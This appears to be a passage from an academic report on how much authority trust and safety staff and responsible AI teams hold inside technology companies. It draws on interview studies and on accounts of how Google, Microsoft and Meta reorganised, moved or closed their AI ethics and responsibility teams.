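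The disagreement depends mostly on what one compares the law with. A DSA audit looks like a poor substitute for what Facebook had in 2018, when every product team had an integrity group, but it looks considerably better than what several companies chose to do voluntarily in 2025. The second comparison seems closer to the actual choice, given how quickly voluntary programmes disappeared in the United States. The complaints from TrustCon are evidence of the burdens of compliance, but the people making them could not observe what their employers would have cut without the law. Keller's concern about lawful speech applies under either comparison, because a legal duty can protect a safety team and still push it to remove too much.

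### Who controls the work now

In the workplace, trust and safety teams lost jobs, influence over products and the power to have their decisions upheld. The interview study *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?* found that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their job properly. Trust and safety workers also lost control over how their work was described to the public, and many decided that responding publicly was too dangerous.

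Legal requirements again gave companies a reason to employ trust and safety staff. A chief executive who is tired of moderation can close a fact-checking programme, but cannot stop filing DSA reports without risking a fine. This helps protect trust and safety jobs, and neither responsible AI staff nor alignment researchers have had protection as broad or as long established.

But other occupations can do the tasks the law requires. Article 41 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations, with qualified compliance officers and direct access to management. Those officers may be lawyers or auditors who have never investigated a scam account. Article 20 gives trust and safety workers a smaller opportunity. It requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on users' complaints but doesn't specify the qualification.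 The association could try to supply one. For now each platform can decide who counts as qualified, and consultancies and software vendors are already offering to do the rest of the work.

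## What interviews show about the power of responsible AI staff

Responsible AI staff have had much less legal backing than trust and safety teams, so their influence over a company depends mostly on whom they can persuade. Most of what researchers know about this influence comes from the staff's own accounts. Those interviewed have different employers and titles but describe a similar job, in which they can find and measure problems in a product but someone else decides whether to fix them.

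### Ethics owners and the beliefs around them

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Every company had more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Two interviewees were outspoken employees with no supervisory duties, and the rest were team leaders or senior staff whose jobs involved ethics. Metcalf and colleagues call such people "ethics owners". In corporate language, a project's owner is responsible for it across several departments, while other people do much of the work.

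Nearly all the interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, had convinced executives that they needed someone to handle ethics, but the executives were less sure where to put that person. Lawyers, policy staff, content moderators and product designers already had a claim to parts of the work, so ethics owners looked for things the company could do but wasn't doing yet. This let them start without taking work from other teams, but those teams already held most of the tasks that came with authority.

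Metcalf and colleagues argue that, to get a hearing, ethics owners have to describe their concerns in terms that fit three beliefs common in Silicon Valley, and that doing so changes the concerns.

Meritocracy is the belief that people succeed through ability, and that the same ability will serve them in other areas. In practice, it makes engineers the judges of harm. The company gives them a code of ethics and trusts them to decide well, so an engineer can dismiss a harm they think is technically unrealistic. If something then goes wrong, the company can blame the engineer instead of changing the organisation.

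Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, turns arguments about values into a search for the right checklist or bias-testing software. One management consultant said that a company would have no issue with its AI if it had curated its data properly and checked it for fairness, but a company could do both for a system that nobody should build. *Ethics Owners*, a follow-up report by Moss and Metcalf, adds that the industry is good at solutions that work at large scale, whereas ethical harms depend on context.

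Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will recognise and reward the best solutions. Under this belief, an ethics process must pay for itself, or at least not get in the way. A senior research manager said that if people see a process as a roadblock with no value, they won't follow it, because they don't have to. An executive worried that a company obeying rules that didn't exist would lose to competitors that ignored them.

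This is a good description of how ethical concerns get reworded, but 17 interviews can't show that the beliefs make ethics owners weak. The research manager's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that nobody had to do what the ethics owners asked. A hospital or bank with quite different beliefs might also ignore an adviser who had no power to stop anything.

### From a finding to a launch

Two later studies looked more closely at authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat and colleagues held 26 interviews with staff from eight companies between February and July 2023. Half the interviewees worked in social media and half at companies that sell to other businesses. The researchers asked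 separately whether staff had managed to set up procedures and whether those procedures had changed any products.

Suppose a responsible AI team finds, six weeks before launch, that a new voice assistant misunderstands older people far more often than younger ones. The team can't stop the launch, because the product manager controls the schedule and the budget. A proper fix might need new recordings of older speakers, which the product manager would have to fund. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had been on a team with its own engineers, designers and managers but no product, so it had to look for products to work on. Another worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. When they joined a high-priority launch to help reduce its harms, they were told that there were three months left and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

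Since the team has no veto, it has to persuade. Ali and colleagues' interviewees tried to find out who had influence on a product team, made sure that person was in the room, and took care not to message engineers too often. Most product teams were friendly, but the interviewees put more effort into teams that cared about the work and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. This probably meant the products that most needed scrutiny got the least. Academics had publicly criticised one director's company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director, who was not in an ethics role, still told Ali and colleagues that there had never been a need to consult the company's fairness team, since the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced.

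Persuasion also depends on knowing people, and technology companies reorganise constantly. An intern on one ethics team had three bosses in three months. After each change, staff have to rebuild the relationships they rely on in place of authority.

To convince the product manager, the team usually has to present its concern as something the manager already cares about. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them instead, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Numbers also help, but they are hard to supply. When an interviewee recommended software for comparing a model's performance across groups, engineers asked whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%. There was often no legal standard to quote, and the answer depends on what one thinks fairness requires. At a company that made its money from user engagement,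 the intern with three bosses had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but never saw any.

Ethics staff have the most influence when they can present a concern as a legal requirement. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a single lawyer declaring something a regulatory requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A public crisis also gives ethics staff influence, but only temporarily. During elections or after bad press, product teams let them make changes they would otherwise have resisted.

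Suppose the team persuades the manager, and the voice assistant launches with the problem fixed. Older customers use it without trouble, and nobody writes a news story about it. The product manager can report new users and revenue, but the responsible AI team can only describe complaints that never arrived. Metcalf and colleagues had noticed the same problem across the industry, where companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch, so others learn from public disasters but hardly at all from quiet successes. At budget time, the team has little to show. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees lost their jobs around the time of the study, and one knew of a senior ethics employee whose work had partly passed to a volunteer after a layoff.

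Responsible AI staff still have some influence. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it wanted to sell that feature, but it accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often launch a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, and improve it later. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" for the AI ethics work that staff manage to persuade their companies to do. This is mostly work that regulators require, that also improves the product for many users, or that responds to a public crisis.

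Much falls outside those categories. One product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no near-term legal risk and a fix would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer on another team wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that the effort was too small to affect its main goals. A third interviewee's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to compliance. The interviewee thought the team was now doing the right thing for the business and the regulator, but not for users.

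The legal argument can also produce bad decisions. A company can lower its risk by blocking or changing outputs that contain words for particular identities. This makes the model less likely to insult a minority group, but also less able to mention the group at all.

Responsible AI staff can get approval to measure a problem much more easily than approval to fix it, because measuring doesn't interfere with anyone else's goals. One small team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so every engineer running a test could see the fairness result next to the business results. That was a real achievement for a small team, but an interviewee admitted that seeing the fairness results didn't mean anyone acted on them.

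Many of the interviewees did not seem to want more power. They thought their main contribution was accurate analysis, and some believed that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated by how often product teams compromised on ethics but still thought this arrangement was right, since the product also had to be useful and affordable. This view has some merit, because a team that answers only for harms would have little reason to approve anything risky, however useful. But people may also learn not to ask for authority they have no chance of getting. In either case, an occupation will have difficulty winning jurisdiction that many of its members don't claim.

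### The personal risk of objecting

Ali and colleagues found that when a company has no formal way to stop a launch, the risk of objecting falls on individuals. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left after realising that if a serious problem turned up close to a launch, they would be the one to see it and would have to act as a whistleblower without any protection. Another said that arguing loudly for more caution was risky because it was "not built into the process". The company also judged people by launches and growth figures, so colleagues who took up an ethical concern could damage their chances of promotion.

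The risk of speaking up isn't spread evenly. A woman of colour in the study observed that the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups and had often experienced discrimination themselves. They felt more obliged to speak up, in workplaces where some of the pushback was openly hostile. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines, as a warning.

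Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and these refusals fit the study's finding fairly well. They could also bias the results in either direction, because people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, while those with the most to fear probably stayed away.

Profit may not be the only cause of these difficulties. In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) describes doing the job at an academic institution, and reports unclear objectives, conflicts of interest and disagreements between disciplines about what counts as knowledge. Burema had to be auditor, teacher, researcher and collaborator. Auditing a colleague's project is awkward for someone who also hopes to work on it, whether or not the organisation seeks a profit. This is one person's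 account, but it suggests that responsible AI staff have little power partly because they criticise their organisation from inside.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

The interviews in these studies are now several years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025, compared the earlier with the later, and found that responsible AI work had become more professional and more routine.

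| Part of the work | Earlier studies, mostly to 2022 | Later studies, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Individual enthusiasts did it informally, or a team reacted to a public incident | Some teams have dedicated procedures and look for bias when they first define the problem |
| Explaining model decisions | Staff improvised their own methods | Some companies set formal requirements and audit against them |
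| Documentation | Often missing or incomplete | Designated staff write it, and for some it counts toward their performance targets |
| Company policy | Principles had little connection with daily work | Some companies have compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees |
| Priority against product work | Low | Still low |

The review therefore updates both Metcalf and colleagues' picture of people searching for a place in the company and Ali and colleagues' finding that the work was mostly informal. Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had described compulsory reviews, in which a product team filled in an impact assessment and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Awareness has also grown. The best evidence is a study by Vaast, in which 26 practitioners were interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023, and saw AI ethics being taken more seriously.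 The review's other comparisons rely on different groups in different years, and those groups may have held different views all along.

The gap that Ahlawat and colleagues found between procedures and products remains. Nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table is a procedure, and a company can have all of them without changing how its product managers make decisions. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues themselves warn of "symbolic compliance", in which committees and documents satisfy a regulator without changing what the company builds. A few studies found that companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

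Training is the other persistent shortage, and more than 120 studies mention it. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the sex column from the data, which doesn't work well because a model can often infer sex from the remaining data. Mistakes like these weaken the occupation's claim to special knowledge, since a product manager has little reason to defer to an expert who misreads fairness measures.

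Smaller studies show that better procedures achieve little without people to carry them out. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After about 22 hours of observation, the researchers concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools was the more pressing problem. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup subject to the EU's AI Act where a single governance officer had been translating the law for engineers. A 90-minute workshop involved the whole team and improved attitudes, but it created no extra capacity, and the officer remained ultimately responsible for compliance.

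The review has its own weaknesses. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use the review counts as progress. The review also makes the early period look slightly worse than it was. It cites Metcalf and colleagues for the claim that companies explicitly instructed staff to respond to public calamities instead of looking for bias, but Metcalf and colleagues described a general tendency in corporate decisions and reported no such instruction.

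The underlying studies are also narrow. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review gives inconsistent figures for American participation, reporting in one place that 130 studies included participants from the United States and in another that the American share was about 38%. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most examined older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may produce a different balance of power.

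### Advice to product managers, service to lawyers

At most of the companies in these studies, responsible AI staff have an advisory role. Their advice can influence decisions, especially when an executive supports it, but the product manager is free to ignore it.

When the work concerns a legal duty, responsible AI staff look more like the lawyers' subordinates. The lawyers decide what the law requires, and the staff run the tests and write the documents. This gives the staff more influence over product teams than they have as advisers, because they can invoke the lawyers' veto. But the legal department also largely sets their priorities, as it did for the team that had to stop explaining AI decisions to users.

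Compulsory reviews could be a third arrangement, in which responsible AI staff share control of a launch. At the more advanced companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, reviewers could require essential changes before a release, which is a gain over 2019. But executives grant this power and can take it back, and the applied scientist whose findings didn't matter worked at a company with such a process.

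Product teams also dispute the expertise of responsible AI staff. Some teams told the staff that they knew their own systems best, and made ethical decisions without consulting them. The staff sometimes had to redo the teams' badly designed fixes, so they probably did know something the teams didn't, but they had no way to make the teams consult them first.

Interviews can't show how often advice from responsible AI staff changes a product, because the staff often don't know what happened after they gave it. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies with fairness tests built into their systems count how often someone approves an update that failed the test. These companies could collect that number from their own records.

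## Google's ethics and responsibility teams, 2018 to 2026

Leaked emails, staff petitions and published memos from Google's disputes over AI ethics show, at least in part, which executives overruled which teams. Interview studies can't show this because they keep their subjects anonymous. Between 2018 and 2026, Google placed responsible AI staff in its research division, a product review team, its main AI laboratory and finally the department that handles lobbying.

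### The AI Principles and two early teams

In 2018 Google responded to protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, by adopting a set of AI Principles. These committed it to aims such as avoiding unfair bias and ruled out some uses, including weapons. The controversy also led it to create a Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. In 2019 Google formed an external advisory council but shut it ten days later, as TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council* reported, so its own employees continued to review projects.

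The Ethical AI team in Google Research, led by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, instead published research on the harms of AI in general. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she said that the team had almost disintegrated two months after she arrived, when Mitchell was about to quit, but had since grown to about 12 people. The team also wanted social scientists, so it read 300 applications by hand and hired two people.

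Other Google teams constantly sent requests to Gebru and her colleagues, and some senior people in Google Cloud took their advice seriously. Gebru thought that certain vice-presidents had no respect for their expertise. But researchers who publish can build a reputation outside the company, so journalists and officials may listen to them even if a vice-president won't.

### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

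In 2020 Gebru, several Google colleagues and outside academics wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. Google had invented the Transformer, the design these models use, and used BERT, one of its own language models, in its search engine.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the four risks set out in the draft. One was the environmental harm from training. The draft cited an earlier estimate that training BERT once produced the equivalent of 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. A much more elaborate training method produced 626,155 pounds, about the lifetime output of five American cars. The draft argued that rich organisations got most of the benefit, while climate change hit marginalised communities hardest.

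Gebru and her coauthors also worried about the training data. Developers had collected so much text from the internet that nobody could check it all for abuse. A model trained on it would miss the new vocabulary of movements such as Black Lives Matter, and would reflect the habits of rich countries, whose people write most of what is online.

Gebru and her coauthors also thought that money and talent were going into ever larger models instead of smaller, carefully chosen datasets and systems that might really understand language. This objection has held up the least well of the four, given how capable large models have become. The remaining risk was that people could be fooled by fluent text, or that the text could be wrong. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

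In Abbott's terms, the paper offered a diagnosis of Google's main line of AI research and a treatment, which was to use less energy, document the data and ask whether a bigger model was worth its costs. A product reviewer would be unlikely to reach that conclusion, because a reviewer starts from a product the company has already decided to build. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that meaningful ethics work has to be able to "question the fundamental premises" of AI.

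### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' accounts in full. Gebru wrote to an internal group for women and their allies that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months the policy staff only asked for updates. Then she got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, and her manager's manager told her "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them.

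Gebru sent six pages of responses and questions and asked for a conversation. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names from it.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it was submitted before they gave feedback. He said a team from several departments decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met conditions that included naming everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. Google accepted this as a resignation.

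The two sides could both be right about the timing, since warning the policy staff two months early is different from giving reviewers a finished draft two weeks early. They also agree that the paper had some kind of approval. Vice reports that Google objected only after approving it internally, and Dean's email mentions an approval before submission.

Dean had a point about efficiency. The two carbon figures differ by a factor of more than 400, so the environmental argument depends heavily on how a company trains its model. But the magazine's reporters read the draft, which had 128 references, and found that it mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work was not enough. Settling disagreements like this one is the job of conference reviewers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked Le Roux's papers for sensitive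 material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

"Fired" seems more accurate than "resigned". Gebru had offered to negotiate a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, but Google chose the date itself and cut off her email while she was on holiday. According to Vice, her manager, Samy Bengio, did not know of any resignation.

The dispute was about discrimination as well as publication, so it is not a clean test of whether ethicists may publish. Much of Gebru's email concerned how Google treated women and Black employees, and in it she told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because she said they made no difference. Google reportedly found the email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru doubted that the paper alone explained the outcome. But Google had ordered the paper's retraction before she sent the email, and that order had already established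 that the company controlled publication.

### Who may diagnose the company's technology

Dean's email gave scientific objections to the paper and did not claim that it revealed trade secrets, which any employer can stop staff from publishing. The managers were therefore claiming the right to judge whether the ethicists' reasoning was good enough, and they relied on reviewers whom the ethicists could not identify or question. A hospital would be claiming the same right if it stopped its surgeons from publishing doubts about its most profitable operation on the grounds that they had overlooked some literature.

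Dean wrote that Google wanted its reviews to be as rigorous as a journal's, and the company could argue that it is entitled to set a standard for papers that carry its name. This would be fair if Google applied the standard to everyone, but Le Roux's experience suggests that it did not.

The draft's argument became public even though Google could decide what its employees put their names to. Emily Bender, a coauthor and tenured professor at the University of Washington, gave the draft to MIT Technology Review, which published a summary two days after Gebru announced her departure. Bender asked the magazine not to name her Google coauthors, for fear of repercussions. The ethicists were gaining public support even as they lost control of their work inside Google. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented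 research censorship".

In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, leaving the team without either of its leaders in under three months. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

That month Google also appointed Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, to run a new centre of expertise in responsible AI (*Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*). Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, present this as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on ethics. Croak took charge of the Ethical AI team and other fairness teams. She reported to Dean, who had helped block the paper and so still oversaw these teams.

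Dean apologised to staff for how he handled Gebru's exit. According to NDTV, Google also promised to grade executives on diversity goals and to hire more human resources staff. These measures addressed Gebru's complaints about discrimination, but they did not give ethics researchers any new right to publish. Gebru wanted more research outside companies, and labour and whistleblower protections for the researchers inside them. She thought that ethicists without such protections risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work.

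### Product review and the 2024 break-up

Jen Gennai, who founded the Responsible Innovation team, led its reviews of more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard. The team did not depend on publishing. Digital Watch reports that most product teams did not have to consult it, although Gennai encouraged them to do so early. The number of reviews is impressive for a largely voluntary service, but it doesn't show how many projects changed as a result.

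The launch of Bard is the best-known test of the reviewers' power. Employees who tried the chatbot before its release called it "a pathological liar" and asked Google to hold it back. Company leaders, including Gennai, overruled team members who wanted to wait, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Gizmodo summarised. The decision was probably not Gennai's alone. But the episode suggests that giving the head of ethics a say in launches does not guarantee much caution, because that person is also under pressure to help the company compete.

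Google broke up the team in early 2024. Gennai left, and 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team in the global affairs division. Google said the work would continue at the centre of its trust and safety efforts, but gave few details of how the reviews would run.

In April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would also move, to Google DeepMind. Google had formed that laboratory a year earlier by merging its Brain team with DeepMind. Pichai wanted the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

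The two jobs that responsible AI staff had done since 2018 now belonged to different parts of the company. Trust and safety had taken over the product reviews, at least on paper, but mostly by absorbing the reviewers, so one occupation had not clearly displaced the other.

The break-up may not have weakened the checks on products. Pichai also wrote in his memo that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A requirement for every launch can constrain a product team more than an optional conversation with an ethicist, if managers can't easily waive it.

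The memo gave speed as the main reason for the changes and ended by warning employees not to use Google "as a personal platform" or fight over disruptive issues. That warning would have given anyone drafting a critical paper reason to be cautious.

In February 2025 Google also changed the standard for the reviews by rewriting its AI Principles and removing the list of uses it had promised to refuse, including weapons. Reviewers who object to a weapons project can no longer cite that promise, as they could in 2019.

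### The move to global affairs in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the laboratory had suffered model delays and lost several prominent people.

Three weeks later Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move to global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy. Drecksler (2026) notes in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that the newspaper had seen the internal email announcing the change. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

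The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. Its work therefore covered both catastrophic risks, which AI safety researchers usually claim as their area, and everyday harms closer to responsible AI. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) calls it a safety team in the headline and a responsibility team in the article.

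Other research teams stayed in DeepMind. Some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to them, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team works on the risks of future systems as capable as people, and none of these reports lists it among the groups leaving. Alignment research therefore seems to have stayed with the developers in DeepMind, while at least some of the testing for weapons risks moved away from them.

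Staff feared losing access to the work of the people who build Gemini, Google's main family of models, and said this could stop them from asking the right research questions. For example, a tester who hears informally that developers have added a large set of chemistry papers to a model's training data can start checking for dangerous knowledge that week. Without that contact, the tester may receive the finished model shortly before launch and run only the standard tests.

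They also worried about their independence, though the move could also protect it, because a team outside the laboratory does not depend for its budget on the people whose models it tests. But the responsibility team now works in global affairs alongside Google's policy staff, and that division has its own stake in the results. Its staff talk to governments about how to regulate AI, and a study showing that chatbots harm some users' mental health could make those conversations harder. In 2020 Gebru complained that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's findings.

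Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them inform the safety of models and products. This makes some sense, because the product reviewers had moved to global affairs in 2024 and, if they are still there, the testers could work with them. But Pichai had moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind that same year so that they would be near the models. Google may have concluded that this arrangement didn't work, but it did not explain in its reply why being near other responsibility staff now mattered more.

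The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because some governance staff inside DeepMind already shared a boss with its policy team. Tom Lue, a vice-president there, oversaw the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to *Tom Lue*, a short Stanford profile.

Executives moved the team's work while integrating DeepMind more closely with the rest of Google, after a difficult period for its models. The reports contain no evidence that trust and safety staff or alignment researchers campaigned to take over the work. The move looks like what Faulconbridge and colleagues call "configurational" boundary work.

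### What each home gave the staff

| Home | Access to models | Freedom to publish | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research (Ethical AI team) | Worked in the same division as model researchers, and advised product teams that asked | Published widely, but managers could order a retraction | No sign of any |
| Responsible Innovation | Saw the projects that teams brought for review | Publishing was not its main job | Mostly advisory, and leaders overruled objections to Bard |
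| Google DeepMind | Probably the best, in the same laboratory as the Gemini developers | Subject to company approval | Tested models, with no reported veto |
| Global affairs | Staff expect less | Staff fear less independence | No reported veto |

Google Research gave ethicists the best chance of influencing people outside the company, until they criticised something Google cared about. The Responsible Innovation team was closer to launch decisions but had less chance to question the technology itself. DeepMind offered the best access, which matters most for finding new risks.

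Being in global affairs could still give the team more influence over launches, even as it loses contact with developers. Ahlawat and colleagues found that executives defer to lawyers more than to ethicists. The team could benefit from this if a law covers the harm in question and the division's lawyers and policy staff are willing to turn a bad test result into a legal requirement.

Staying in the laboratory doesn't guarantee influence either. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts appealing to Dean and proposing a framework, which was not evaluated before Google signed. Hassabis then insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rewrite unless he meant the general aims.

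In November 2026, employees at DeepMind's London offices were still objecting to legal limits on what they could say in public (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). A day later, Breese (2026) reported in *‘Nice face of the devil’* that Google had reversed its position on silencing former staff after the resignation of Sofia Liguori, who spoke publicly about the company's cloud contract with Israel. The reversal helps people who have already left, but it would not have let Gebru publish her paper while she still worked at Google.

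## Microsoft and Meta: ethics teams closed, review procedures kept

Google mostly moved its responsible AI staff between divisions, whereas Microsoft and Meta closed or broke up three teams between September 2022 and November 2023 that had studied how products might harm people. Both companies kept reviewing products for risk, and Microsoft now does far more formal review than it did then.

### Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, and Ethics and Society

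Until March 2023, Microsoft had four groups working on responsible AI: the Aether committee, the Office of Responsible AI, the Ethics and Society team, and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering. The last of these built systems and tools that helped engineers follow the company's rules, according to Microsoft (2021). Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether (short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research") in 2016. Its members are experts from research, engineering, law and policy who advise the company's leaders. Its working groups study subjects such as bias and the explanation of AI decisions.

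Aether originally did more than advise. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, one of Aether's working groups proposed in 2017 that a special committee review "sensitive" uses of AI before deployment and possibly stop them. A use is sensitive if it could seriously injure someone physically or psychologically, affect their legal position or life opportunities, or restrict their human rights. Software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would qualify.

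In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over these reviews. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, leads it. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* lists four functions for the office: writing company-wide rules, helping teams and customers follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and working on public policy. Its main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, requires product teams to assess the impact of their systems. Most staff in the interview studies had to persuade product teams to consult them, but Microsoft's teams must report sensitive uses to this office.

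The Ethics and Society team worked on product design inside Microsoft's AI organisation. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee as saying that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team explained this to them and wrote rules where the company had none. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product could cause. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

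### Why Microsoft closed Ethics and Society

A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, told its members that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft later told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society. Montgomery refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not go away.

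On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft told Platformer that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing, and that over six years it had added people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That period covers nearly the programme's whole history, so the reply didn't show whether staffing had risen or fallen since 2020.

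Two months later, Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) gave more detail. The company had moved some Ethics and Society staff into user research and design teams and invested in the team behind its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. Closing the rest of Ethics and Society affected seven people. Microsoft said nearly 350 people now worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

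Microsoft did not say why it kept Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, but their positions in the company suggest some reasons. Aether is a committee of experts from across the company, so closing it would probably have saved little money. The Office of Responsible AI dealt with governments and wrote rules for the whole company, and Crampton reported to Smith rather than to an executive with a product to ship. Ethics and Society belonged to the organisation under the most pressure to launch. Executives could also present its closure as a transfer of expertise to product teams, which would have been harder to do with an office that sets rules for all of them.

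The closure shifted more work within responsible AI than to another occupation. Policy staff and lawyers continued their reviews, while a group of designers and philosophers lost their team. Neither account suggests that the Office of Responsible AI wanted this.

One of the team's last projects was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E. Testers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The memo proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users who searched for an artist could buy real work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. These accounts could both be true if the company made other changes.

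The memo warned of damage to Microsoft's brand as well as to artists, much as Ali and colleagues' interviewees presented ethics as a matter of product quality. But an unrequested memo can be a problem for a company, because it may later show a court that the company knew of a risk and launched anyway. The records of a standard review usually also show what the company did about the risk, so executives have a reason to prefer standard reviews.

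### Meta's two teams

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about 20 engineers, ethicists and others, who looked for potential harms to society in the company's products. For example, the team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. A reviewer checking only for privacy problems or illegal content might have approved that feature.

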